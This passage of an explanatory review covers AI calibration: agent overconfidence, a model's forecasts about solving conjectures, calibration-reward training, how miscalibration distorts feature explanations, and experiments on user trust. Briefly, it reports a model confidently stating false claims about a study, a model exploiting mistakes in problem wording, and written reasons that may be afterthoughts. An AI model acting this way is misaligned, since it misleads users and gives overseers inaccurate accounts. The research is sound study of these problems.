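| GLM-5.3 | 85 | 93% | 92% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 76 | 94% | 93% | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 99% | 80% | 0.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 101 | 97% | 78% | 0.21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by 17 percentage points on these answers, and Gemini and Muse Spark by about 19. Qwen and GLM were nearly calibrated when their stated confidence was high but overconfident when it was lower. For example, Qwen was right on 14 of the 24 answers where its stated confidence was between 80% and 89%.

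GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. In about 25 of its 123 attempts with the full collection, it used up its search budget and had to answer with what it had found. It got only 11 of these right. But it stated a confidence below 90% on only five answers across all 123 attempts, so at least about 20 of the forced answers had a confidence of 90% or more. Sánchez also gave the model a quiz about charts, with 34 questions in three versions each. Judged on the quiz alone, the model would seem well calibrated, because its stated confidence averaged 97.9% and it was right 97.1% of the time.

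The study's exact figures are uncertain, partly because the three answers to each question are not independent. But even if repeating the questions added no information, the margin of error on GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy would be about 12 percentage points, less than the 17-point gap.

The automatic grader was a bigger problem, because it sometimes marked correct answers wrong when they were in an unexpected form, such as a date written differently. When Sánchez allowed for such differences, 46 answers changed from wrong to right, an average of about four for each model and condition. Two questions were also faulty. Under the original grading, 72% of the wrong answers with a numerical confidence had a confidence of at least 80%. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%. Some of the measured overconfidence comes from the grader, but many confident errors remain.

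This test is the closest in this section to professional use, because the agents had to find the evidence themselves among irrelevant files. But the documents and the questions both came from Sánchez's project. Real users might ask easier or vaguer questions, and the share of each would affect the calibration.

Sánchez also describes a case from actual use. While helping to prepare the paper, Claude Fable 5 presented accurate tables of results and three false claims about the study's design in the same confident tone. The model stated no confidence percentages, and a single conversation cannot show how often this happens. But one confidence figure for the whole response could not have distinguished the accurate results from the false claims.

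### A model's forecasts of which conjectures it could solve

A user may want to know whether a model is likely to succeed before paying for a long attempt. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict this for unsolved mathematics. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, with a probability for each. The model then tried to solve them between 12 August and 1 September 2026, using web search, computation and several copies working in parallel.

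The researchers counted 87 of the 100 problems. They excluded eight that someone had solved before the model made its forecasts, two where the model had exploited a mistake in the wording, and three without a clear true-or-false question. The model's average forecast for the remaining 87 was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, or 10%, and a formal proof checker verified each solution. The ECE was 0.51. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by forecasting 50% for every problem.

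| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The forecasts were still of some use for choosing problems. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. But with only nine successes, the AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.2. The successes were also not all independent, because the model solved two linked problems with one argument and three with another.

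Choosing its own problems may have contributed to the model's overconfidence. Suppose it considers 1,000 conjectures, each with a 10% chance of success, and gives 900 of them a probability of 5% and the other 100 a probability of 55%. Its average forecast is 10%, which is correct. But if it lists only the conjectures to which it gives at least a 50% chance, it selects the 100 that it overestimated, and forecasts 55 successes when about 10 would be expected.

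If a model is calibrated at every confidence level, this kind of selection cannot make it overconfident. Half of the problems it gives a 50% chance will be solvable, however many others it leaves out. The study therefore shows that this model's forecasts above 50% were far too high for problems like these, but not that it overestimates its chances on problems in general, because we don't know what it would have forecast for the ones it left out.

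Every problem also had to be unsolved, which excluded the easier ones that mathematicians had already solved. A forecaster who judges the remaining problems by their resemblance to solved ones will tend to be too optimistic.

This test is realistic for a mathematician choosing what to work on, and the results support using the forecasts as a ranking but not as probabilities. They provide little evidence about calibration on everyday questions, most of which someone has already answered.

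### Humanity's Last Exam

Strong models have some of their worst calibration figures on Humanity's Last Exam. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's confidence by agreement among its repeated answers and found an ECE of 0.45 to 0.47 on the exam. The exam's designers kept questions that leading models of the time had failed to answer, which makes the error larger than it would be on an ordinary selection of expert questions.

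Even a perfectly calibrated model can look overconfident on this test, as on others built from questions that models got wrong. Calibration at every confidence level protects against this in the conjecture study but not here, because the designers selected questions by whether models had answered them correctly, not by the model's own confidence. The effect is weaker for later models such as GPT-5.4, which share only some of the earlier models' mistakes.

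An ECE of 0.47 on this exam shows how unreliable a model's confidence can be on questions it wrongly treats as answerable. Measuring how far to trust GPT-5.4 on ordinary work requires a different test.

### Training models to state calibrated confidence

If a reward for correct answers alone makes stated confidence worse, an obvious remedy is to reward accurate confidence as well. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this with the Brier score. Apart from constants and a reward for correct formatting, the reward for an answer is

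reward = c − (p − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the confidence that the model states afterwards.

If the model has a 70% chance of being right, it gets the highest average reward by stating 0.7, and that reward is 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49. Without the first term, c, the average would be −0.21, and the model could get a higher reward, 0, by stating a confidence of 0 in an answer certain to be wrong. Including c makes the best average reward equal to the square of the chance of being right, so the model always gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

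CALIBER, the method that Finlay and colleagues developed, asks for a confidence twice, once before the model starts reasoning and once after it has answered. The reward is

reward = c + f + [1 − (p_before − s)²] + [1 − (p_after − c)²],

where f is 1 if the response has the required format, and s is the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question. If the model gets six of eight attempts right, for example, the best confidence to state before reasoning is 0.75 for all eight. Afterwards, it should be as close as possible to 1 for the six correct answers and 0 for the two wrong ones. The confidence before reasoning therefore measures how hard the question is for the model, and the confidence afterwards measures whether this particular answer is right.

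Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested the models on similar problems and on three unfamiliar tasks: GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The table gives the ECE of the stated confidence, which for CALIBER is the confidence stated after the answer.

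| Test | Model size | Before this training | Correctness reward only | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar mathematics | 7B | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| Similar mathematics | 30B | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 7B | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
| GPQA | 30B | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
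| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

Both methods greatly improved calibration, even on tasks unlike those used in training. On the mathematics problems, accuracy was only 1 to 2 percentage points lower with CALIBER than with the correctness reward alone. RLCR reduced accuracy more in one case, where the larger model scored 43% on GPQA instead of 60%.

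The researchers also swapped CALIBER's two targets, training the model to predict the correctness of one attempt before reasoning and its general success rate after answering. This raised the ECE on all three unfamiliar tasks for both models. On GPQA, the larger model's ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.143. CALIBER's calibration therefore seems to depend on matching each target to the information available at that point, not just on asking for confidence twice.

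The results on unfamiliar tasks are more convincing than those on mathematics, because the researchers used the mathematics test to choose which saved version of each model to report. But a low ECE did not always come with good discrimination. On GPQA, the smaller model's AUROC after CALIBER was 0.585, within 0.001 of its value before training. The training brought the model's confidence closer to its average accuracy, but that confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The larger model's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

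On SimpleQA, both models answered only about 5% of the questions correctly, so they should have stated very low confidence on nearly all of them. CALIBER more than halved the ECE to 0.30 and 0.40, but these are still large errors. A user who asks such a model about obscure facts would see confidence figures that are much too high.

TriviaQA and SimpleQA are closer to some uses than ConfidenceBench is, because they ask for an answer without listing options, but their questions are still short and have one accepted answer. Finlay and colleagues leave tool use and longer conversations to future work, so it is unclear whether the training would correct the kind of overconfidence that Sánchez found in agents.

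Early-uncertainty-anchored calibration, which Xie and colleagues propose, suits developers who fine-tune a model to choose among fixed answers. It uses their finding that calibration is best early in training. The developer saves a copy of the model at the point where its ECE on separate validation questions is lowest, then trains with an added penalty for moving away from that copy's probabilities:

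loss = log loss + α × D(early, current) + β × D(prototype, current).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and α and β set the strength of each penalty. The "prototype" probabilities come from the early copy's internal activations. An answer's prototype probability is high if the question's activations resemble those of other training questions with that answer.

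Suppose the early copy gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.7. Ordinary training would push this towards 1. With α = 1 and without the prototype term, the loss is lowest at 0.85, halfway between 0.7 and 1. If the early copy already gave the correct option 0.99, the penalty makes almost no difference. The method therefore limits confidence mainly on questions where the early copy was uncertain.

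Xie and colleagues tested the method on three language models with about 8 billion parameters and five image classifiers, and reported better calibration than competing methods achieved. The language tests used multiple-choice questions, with the probability of the chosen option as the confidence, so they do not show whether the method would make a chatbot's stated percentages better calibrated. The method also depends on the validation questions used to select the early copy. If users ask different questions, the copy may be overconfident on them too, and the penalty would preserve that error.

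## How miscalibrated confidence distorts explanations

Many methods explain a prediction by changing the input and recording how the model's probability changes. Errors in those probabilities carry over to the explanation, which can rank the wrong feature first even when the predicted label is correct.

### How LIME and Shapley values work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and Shapley values are two of the best-known feature attribution methods. Both work with any model that outputs probabilities. They remove features from the input and measure how much the probability of the predicted label changes. Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so these methods replace the feature with a neutral value, such as zeros or a blur for part of an image, or the average for a number in a table.

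LIME makes many copies of the input, each with a different selection of features removed, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a weighted sum to the results:

probability ≈ b + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d,

where d is the number of features and zᵢ is 1 if a copy keeps feature i and 0 if not. Copies that are closer to the original count for more in the fit. The importance of feature i is its weight, wᵢ.

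Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S and i) − v(S)).

Here v(S) is the probability the model gives when it uses only the features in S, and |S| is the number of features in S. If we add the features one at a time in random order, φᵢ is the average rise in probability when we add feature i. The scores add up to the difference between the probability with every feature and the probability with none. Calculating them exactly requires running the model on every combination of features, about a million runs for 20 features, so software usually estimates them from a sample.

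### How wrong probabilities reverse a ranking

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.95 probability of pneumonia based on two features, a cough (A) and low blood oxygen (B). The last column of the table shows the calibrated probabilities. For example, among patients who get 0.70 from the model after the cough is removed from their records, 80% have pneumonia.

| Features kept | Model's probability | Calibrated probability |
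|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Low oxygen only (A removed) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Cough only (B removed) | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Removing the cough lowers the model's own probability by 0.25 and removing low oxygen lowers it by 0.20, so the cough looks more important. The calibrated probability drops by 0.10 and 0.25 respectively, so low oxygen is more important. The ranking by Shapley values also reverses, from 0.25 for the cough and 0.20 for low oxygen with the model's probabilities to 0.125 and 0.275 with the calibrated ones. With two features and equal weight on all four copies, LIME gives the same scores.

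The reversal happens because the errors differ between rows. If every probability in the table were too high by 0.05, the drops would be correct and so would the explanation. A calibration test on ordinary patients would not reveal the problem, because it covers only the first row.

### Calibration on altered inputs

An explanation method that sets half of an image's pixels to zero creates a distribution shift, because a typical training set contains no similar images. Decker and colleagues measured calibration on inputs with missing features. For two types of network, the calibration error, averaged over ten tabular datasets, tended to grow as they removed more features. Most of the image models they tested followed the same pattern, but ResNet50 was worst calibrated when only a small share of the image was missing.

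In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) recalibrated image classifiers and compared their saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction, before and after. The maps changed most for two methods that use only the model's outputs, RISE and Meaningful Perturbation. They changed less for two methods that use gradients, which measure how quickly the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. With two labels, temperature scaling multiplies all the gradients for an image by the same number, so the pixels' relative importance stays the same.

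Scafarto and colleagues tested whether the new maps were better by blurring pixels in order of importance and tracking how quickly confidence in the predicted label fell. A faster fall suggests that the map highlights pixels the model relies on. Recalibration made confidence fall faster for the two output-based methods and had little effect on the others. The output-based maps also became less noisy.

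The evidence is limited because the blurring test uses the model's confidence on damaged images, which may itself be miscalibrated. The researchers also left out three other methods that use the model's internals, after early experiments showed little effect, and did not test LIME or Shapley values. The finding therefore applies to only some explanation methods.

### Information minus calibration error

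Some explanations concern a model as a whole and show which features help it most across all cases. For these, Decker and colleagues define the predictive power of a set of features as how much lower the log loss is when the model keeps them than when it keeps nothing. They prove that

predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error.

The baseline bias measures how far the model's output is from the true base rates when all its input is removed. The information is the mutual information between the model's output and the correct label, which measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the label. The calibration error is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true label frequencies at each output and the output itself.

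The baseline bias is the same for every set of features, so it cannot change their ranking, but the calibration error can. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and the model gives a 0.5 probability of disease when it keeps no features, so the baseline bias is 0. With only feature A, its confidence is always 0.90, but it is right 75% of the time. With only feature B, its confidence is 0.70, and it is right 70% of the time. In both cases it predicts disease for half the patients and is equally accurate whether or not it predicts disease.

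| Feature kept | Confidence | Accuracy | Information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

B appears twice as useful as A, although the model's output contains more information about the disease when the model keeps A. If the model output 0.75 with A alone, the calibration error would be zero and A's predictive power would be 0.13.

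A model that is calibrated on every altered input has a predictive power equal to the information in its output. This can be less than the information in the features, because the model may have learned to use them badly. The formula is exact, but it describes average loss over many cases, so it does not measure the error in the explanation of one patient's prediction.

### ReCalX: a temperature for each level of removal

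Ordinary temperature scaling fits one number to intact inputs. Decker and colleagues propose ReCalX, which fits a different temperature for each share of removed features:

1. **Levels.** Divide the share of removed features, from 0 to 1, into ten equal ranges.
2. **Altered cases.** For each range, take labelled cases and remove random sets of features of the right size. The researchers used 200 cases with ten random removals each, which gave 2,000 altered inputs per range.
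3. **Fitting.** Choose the temperature for that range that gives the lowest log loss on those inputs, using their true labels.
4. **Explaining.** Whenever LIME or a Shapley calculation runs the model, apply the temperature for the share of features then missing.

The next table gives the largest calibration error at any level of removal for four image models, with parts of each image removed by setting their pixels to zero.

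| Model | Uncorrected | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

These errors are KL divergences, not gaps in probability. For comparison, a two-label model that has 0.90 confidence in its predictions has an error of about 0.26 if it is right 63% of the time, and about 0.008 if it is right 86% of the time.

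Ordinary temperature scaling helped three of these models but raised the error of ViT, a Vision Transformer, from 0.262 to 0.306. On tabular data it raised the largest error in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. This can happen when a model is underconfident on intact inputs and overconfident on altered ones, because a temperature that raises confidence on intact inputs also raises it on altered ones. ReCalX lowered the largest error in every case, though only from 0.083 to 0.077 for one network on credit data.

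ReCalX would not repair the pneumonia example. The example has two features, so removing either one removes half of them, and ReCalX gives both altered inputs the same temperature. With two labels, no shared temperature can move 0.70 above 0.75. The errors also cancel out, because 0.70 and 0.75 have the same average as 0.80 and 0.65, so fitting the temperature would correct almost nothing. Fixing this would require calibrating separately for the removal of each feature, which would take more labelled data. With three or more features, ReCalX can change a ranking because it can correct small and large removals by different amounts.

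### Whether ReCalX improves explanations

Lower calibration error does not guarantee a better explanation, so Decker and colleagues also tested the explanations directly. They ranked the features of tabular datasets by their average Shapley values over 1,000 cases, removed the top features, and retrained the model without them. If the ranking is good, the retrained model should do much worse. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features increased the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original ranking. Wherever the rankings differed on the four datasets in the main comparison, the ReCalX ranking led to the larger loss.

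This test measures how much a newly trained model depends on a feature, which may differ from how much the original model used it. Suppose a model relies on a patient's weight in kilograms, and the data also contain the weight in pounds. Removing the kilogram values and retraining does not hurt performance, because the new model uses the pound values instead. The test supports ReCalX as a way to find features that matter in the data, but it is weaker evidence about which features the original model used.

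ReCalX also made explanations more stable. The researchers changed 200 images very slightly and measured how much the explanations changed. For ViT with LIME and zeroed pixels, the average change fell from 1.50 to 1.16, and it fell for all four models with every explanation and removal method tested. But stability does not show that an explanation is right, because a method that gave every feature the same score for every image would be perfectly stable.

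An earlier version of the work, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), compared importance scores with the parts of an image that people considered important. For DenseNet with Shapley values, ReCalX raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.24. For the same model, the share of positive importance inside a box around the labelled object rose only from 0.36 to 0.38. Agreement with people is a doubtful goal, because an accurate explanation of a model that recognises cows by the grass around them should highlight the grass.

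### The guarantee for a single explanation

Decker and colleagues also prove a limit on how far one explanation can be from the explanation a perfectly calibrated model would give. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) × sum of (actual score − ideal score)² ≤ 2C + √(8 ln(1/δ)),

where the sum covers all d features and C is the largest calibration error under any set of removals. This form applies to methods that calculate scores as bounded weighted sums of the model's outputs, including LIME and Shapley values.

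For Shapley values of a probability, the limit is too high to be useful at the usual 95% probability. Setting δ to 0.05 makes the last term √(8 × 3.0), or about 4.9. Each Shapley value lies between −1 and 1, so an actual and an ideal value differ by at most 2, and their squared difference is at most 4. A limit of 4.9 or more so excludes nothing, even for a model with no calibration error. The last term drops below 4 only if we accept a limit that holds with a probability of less than about 86%.

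The term 2C is more informative by itself, because it limits the average squared difference over many inputs. This follows from two steps for Shapley values:

- By Pinsker's inequality, the squared error in a probability is at most half the KL divergence. For each set of removals it is therefore at most C/2 on average.
- A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two probabilities. The square of a difference is at most twice the sum of the two squares, which gives 2 × (C/2 + C/2) = 2C.

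If the largest errors measured for ViT held for every set of removals, ReCalX would lower this limit from 0.52 to 0.016. The square root of the limit bounds the typical error in a score, which would therefore be at most 0.12 instead of 0.72. But an image divided into 50 regions may have scores that average only 0.02, so an error of 0.12 would still be large. The error for a particular set of removals could also be higher than the measured errors, because those are pooled over random removals of similar size.

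The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect better explanations on average when a model is calibrated on altered inputs, but no useful assurance about any single explanation. A large C also doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, since equal errors in all the probabilities would leave the scores unchanged. The main evidence for ReCalX comes from its experiments.

### Calibrated Explanations

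Löfström and colleagues take a different approach and build the explanation from probabilities that already have intervals. Their method, Calibrated Explanations, is for predictions with two possible labels. It uses Venn-Abers prediction to give the patient a calibrated probability p, then changes one feature at a time to other values and calculates a new probability p′ for each. The weight of a feature is

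weight = p − average of p′ over the other values.

Suppose a patient who smokes has a calibrated probability of lung disease of 0.65. The method changes "smoker" to "former smoker", which gives a probability of 0.55 (interval 0.50 to 0.60), and then to "never smoked", which gives 0.41 (interval 0.35 to 0.45). These two probabilities average 0.48, so smoking has a weight of 0.17, the difference between 0.65 and that average. LIME's weights have no such exact meaning, because they come from an approximate fit.

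The weight also has an interval. The upper ends of the two intervals average 0.525 and the lower ends average 0.425, so the weight ranges from 0.65 − 0.525 to 0.65 − 0.425, or from about 0.13 to 0.23. The method can also show the alternatives directly, for example that the probability would be 0.41 if the patient had never smoked. Counterfactual explanations like this one describe how a different input would change the prediction.

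The interval leaves out some uncertainty, because the calculation treats the patient's own probability as exactly 0.65. If Venn-Abers prediction gave this patient a range from 0.60 to 0.75, the weight could be from about 0.08 to 0.33. Changing one feature at a time also hides the effect of features that can substitute for each other. If either a cough or a fever is enough for the model to predict pneumonia, changing only one of them has no effect, so both get a weight near 0.

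Calibration is less certain for the altered patients than for the real one. Venn-Abers prediction is fitted to real cases, so it is reliable for real patients with a given score. A copy of a heavy smoker's record marked "never smoked" may still show a smoker's lungs, and few real patients look like that. Changing a feature to another ordinary value is probably less disruptive than setting it to zero, but it can still create cases the calibration data did not cover.

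Löfström and colleagues tested the method on 25 standard datasets and concluded that it is fast, reliable, stable and robust. They call a method stable if repeated runs give the same explanation, and robust if small changes to the input make little difference to the explanation. LIME often gives different explanations on repeated runs, partly because it chooses its altered copies at random. Stability and robustness are useful when someone has to justify the same decision more than once, but a stable and robust explanation can still give the wrong weights.

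### Faithful to the model or true of the world

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction. It is true of the world if the relationship it describes holds outside the model. The pneumonia classifier, for example, learned to recognise the scanner that took most of its pneumonia X-rays. An explanation that highlights the scanner's mark is faithful, but the mark does not cause pneumonia. An explanation that highlights a shadow on the lung may be medically sound but wrong about how the model reached its prediction.

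This distinction helps to answer the objection that recalibration changes the model we want to explain. If a model gives 0.95 and someone explains a corrected 0.90, the explanation is about a different number. Decker and colleagues reply that temperature scaling preserves the predicted label and the mutual information between the output and the correct label. No information is lost, because anyone who knows the temperature can recover the original probabilities. Scafarto and colleagues also used Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method that, unlike temperature scaling, can change the predicted label.

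ReCalX keeps the label and the information but changes the importance scores, as intended. Which scores are right depends on the question. Suppose a hospital refers every patient with a raw score above 0.90 to a specialist, and a patient asks why she was referred. Her referral depended on the raw probabilities, so the explanation should use them, even if they are miscalibrated. A researcher who wants to know which symptoms indicate pneumonia needs calibrated probabilities. If the hospital shows doctors a corrected confidence, an explanation of the raw score next to it would be confusing, because the contributions would add up to a different number.

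Löfström and colleagues start from the second purpose and assume that explaining a badly calibrated model is of questionable value for decisions, because the model does not reflect reality. This assumption is reasonable for a doctor choosing a treatment, but an engineer looking for faults may learn most from an explanation of the uncorrected model.

Calibration does not make an explanation causal. If 90% of the X-rays from one scanner show pneumonia and the model gives them all 0.90, it is calibrated on those X-rays, and the scanner's mark will rightly get a high importance score. But moving a patient to another scanner would change the prediction without changing whether the patient has pneumonia. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* that scores from SHAP, a widely used method of calculating Shapley values, and LIME do not imply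 causality.

### When to withhold an explanation

A prediction and its explanation can differ in certainty. A model may be almost certain to be right that a patient has pneumonia because several symptoms point to it, while the importance the explanation assigns to each symptom varies widely with small changes to the input.

Zhu and colleagues propose choosing an explanation according to why the prediction is uncertain. If the model has seen too little data like the current case (epistemic uncertainty), they would withhold the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks knowledge. If there is enough data but similar cases have different outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty), they would show a counterfactual explanation, because a small change is often enough to alter the prediction. If both kinds of uncertainty are low, they would show importance scores.

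Their experiments support the choice between the last two. As aleatoric uncertainty rose, importance scores became less stable, and the nearest real case with a different label was usually closer. Withholding explanations is sensible in principle, but it depends on the model detecting unfamiliar cases. Most models did this badly when Ulmer and colleagues tested them on intensive care records.

Assigning 80% confidence to an explanation is harder than assigning it to a prediction. A prediction is right or wrong, so people can eventually check its confidence against outcomes. The sampling error in an importance score is easy to measure by rerunning the calculation with more samples. But there is no known correct answer for whether the score describes the model's reasoning, so nobody can test whether confidence in an explanation is calibrated.

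### Written reasons from language models

When a language model explains its answer in words, it does not remove features to test how they affected the answer. The explanation's token probabilities, like the answer's, measure only how likely the model is to write those words. A fluent reason that follows a familiar pattern therefore gets high probabilities whether or not it is true or influenced the answer.

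In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) made one of the first attempts to measure certainty about such reasons. They tested InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long superseded, on 100 questions from each of five datasets of mathematics and common-sense problems. The models either scored how important each word of the question was or set out their reasoning step by step. When asked for their confidence in these explanations, the models gave 94% on average and often 100%.

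Tanneru and colleagues call this overconfidence. Strictly, establishing overconfidence requires knowing what share of the explanations was right, and no such share exists for importance scores. The stated confidence was still of little use, because nearly identical confidence values cannot separate good explanations from bad ones.

They also measured how consistent the explanations were when they reworded each question ten times, or asked the same question five times with random sampling. For word scores, they checked whether the three most important words were the same and in the same order. For reasoning, a second model checked whether each step in one explanation had an equivalent in the other. Explanations of correct answers were more consistent on average than explanations of wrong ones.

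More consistent explanations also tended to be more faithful. To test the faithfulness of step-by-step reasoning, the researchers cut it off early and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with most of the steps missing, the steps may be a justification added afterwards. The researchers could measure this only for whole datasets, so the comparison for reasoning rests on five points, four of which fitted the pattern. Five points are too few to justify judging the faithfulness of a single explanation by its consistency. A model may also repeat a false reason, just as it can repeat a wrong answer.

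Results for these three models may not hold for current ones, which reason at much greater length. But Claude Fable 5's uniformly confident tone in the conversation Sánchez describes suggests that the problem persists.

A better test of a written reason is to change what it refers to. If a model's written reason for rejecting a loan application is the applicant's low income, someone can raise the income in the application, keep everything else the same, and run the model again several times. If the rejections continue at the same rate, income was probably not decisive. If they stop, there is some evidence that the reason describes the model's decision, but checking whether low income predicts default requires repayment records.

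## How miscalibrated confidence changes what users trust

Suppose a classifier shows a doctor the label "pneumonia", a confidence of 0.90 and an image that highlights a shadow on the lung. The doctor can trust each of these separately. She trusts the prediction if she believes this patient has pneumonia, and the confidence if she believes predictions like this one are right about 90% of the time. She trusts the explanation if she believes the shadow led the model to its answer, or that such a shadow is a sign of pneumonia. If she recognises the shadow herself, she may be certain of the diagnosis and think 0.90 is too low.

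Few experiments measure all three. Many measure only reliance, meaning whether people follow the AI's advice, and treat it as a sign of trust.

### Miscalibrated confidence without explanations

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for the second and 80% for the third. People without AI help were right 65% of the time on the same photographs.

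After ten practice photographs without feedback, the researchers asked participants whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed the problem. Participants also rated their trust in the AI's confidence, its predictions and its overall capability. None of these ratings differed significantly between the three groups.

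Their behaviour did differ on 30 further photographs. The next table shows the researchers' measures of accepting wrong advice (the misuse rate) and rejecting correct advice (the disuse rate).

| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

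A gain of 11.9 points would take a typical person from 65% to 77%, better than the AI's own 70%. With the overconfident AI, the same person would reach only 72%. The AI's incorrect confidence figures changed what participants did, even though most had not noticed the errors and their trust ratings showed no sign of a problem.

Calibration in this experiment refers only to average confidence. Individual confidence figures varied by up to 15 points around that average, and Li and colleagues do not say that the 70% group's figures matched accuracy at every confidence level.

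In the second experiment, participants learned at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. During practice, they also learned whether each of their final answers was right and, at the end, how accurate the AI had been. This time 74% recognised overconfidence and 76% recognised underconfidence, but their results were hardly better. With the overconfident AI, the misuse rate fell from 41% to 32% while the disuse rate rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points instead of 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

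The likely reason is that participants who distrusted the confidence figures came to distrust the predictions too. With the overconfident AI, average trust in its confidence justifiably fell from 4.9 to 4.2. Average trust in its predictions also fell, from 5.2 to 4.4, although they were as accurate as before. A participant who knew that the confidence figures were 10 points too high could have subtracted 10 and kept using them. The instructions may have made this harder, because their example of overconfidence was an AI with 90% confidence that was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

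Comparisons between the two experiments are weaker evidence than comparisons within each, because Li and colleagues randomly assigned people to an AI but not to an experiment. They also gave the warning and the feedback together, so we cannot tell which reduced trust. Nobody in either experiment saw an explanation, so the results concern only confidence and predictions.

### How confident errors affect later trust

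Users who learn whether an AI's answers were right can lose trust in it quickly. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar et al., 2023) tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions with fictional premises, so they could not know the answers or look them up. Each question came with an AI's answer and confidence. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the outcome.

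One group saw only ordinary questions. Another saw ten ordinary questions, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary questions. After the errors, this second group bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 in the first group. They correctly judged whether the AI was right 78% of the time, compared with 89%, and earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2. A third group saw five correct answers given with very low confidence in place of the five wrong ones. Their bets fell less, and they earned 4.2 cents per question.

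In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors. A single error lowered bets by an estimated 0.5 cents, which could have been chance. Five errors lowered them by 1.4 cents. On the last 20 questions, people who had seen five errors were still betting less, at 5.3 cents on average compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen none. With seven or nine errors, earnings fell further but bets did not.

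On the ordinary questions, the AI's confidence was not calibrated in the usual sense. Every answer with a confidence above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong, so participants could learn to believe the AI whenever its confidence was above about half. The five errors broke that rule. Participants bet on their own judgement of whether the AI was right, and they could also win by betting that it was wrong. A low bet therefore shows that a participant is no longer sure how to interpret the confidence figure, not that they think the AI is usually wrong.

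This helps explain why so few people noticed miscalibration in Li and colleagues' first experiment, where they never learned which answers were right. Many real users are in the same position. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may not find out for a year, if ever, that the answer was wrong, so overconfidence can keep misleading people without reducing their trust in the system.

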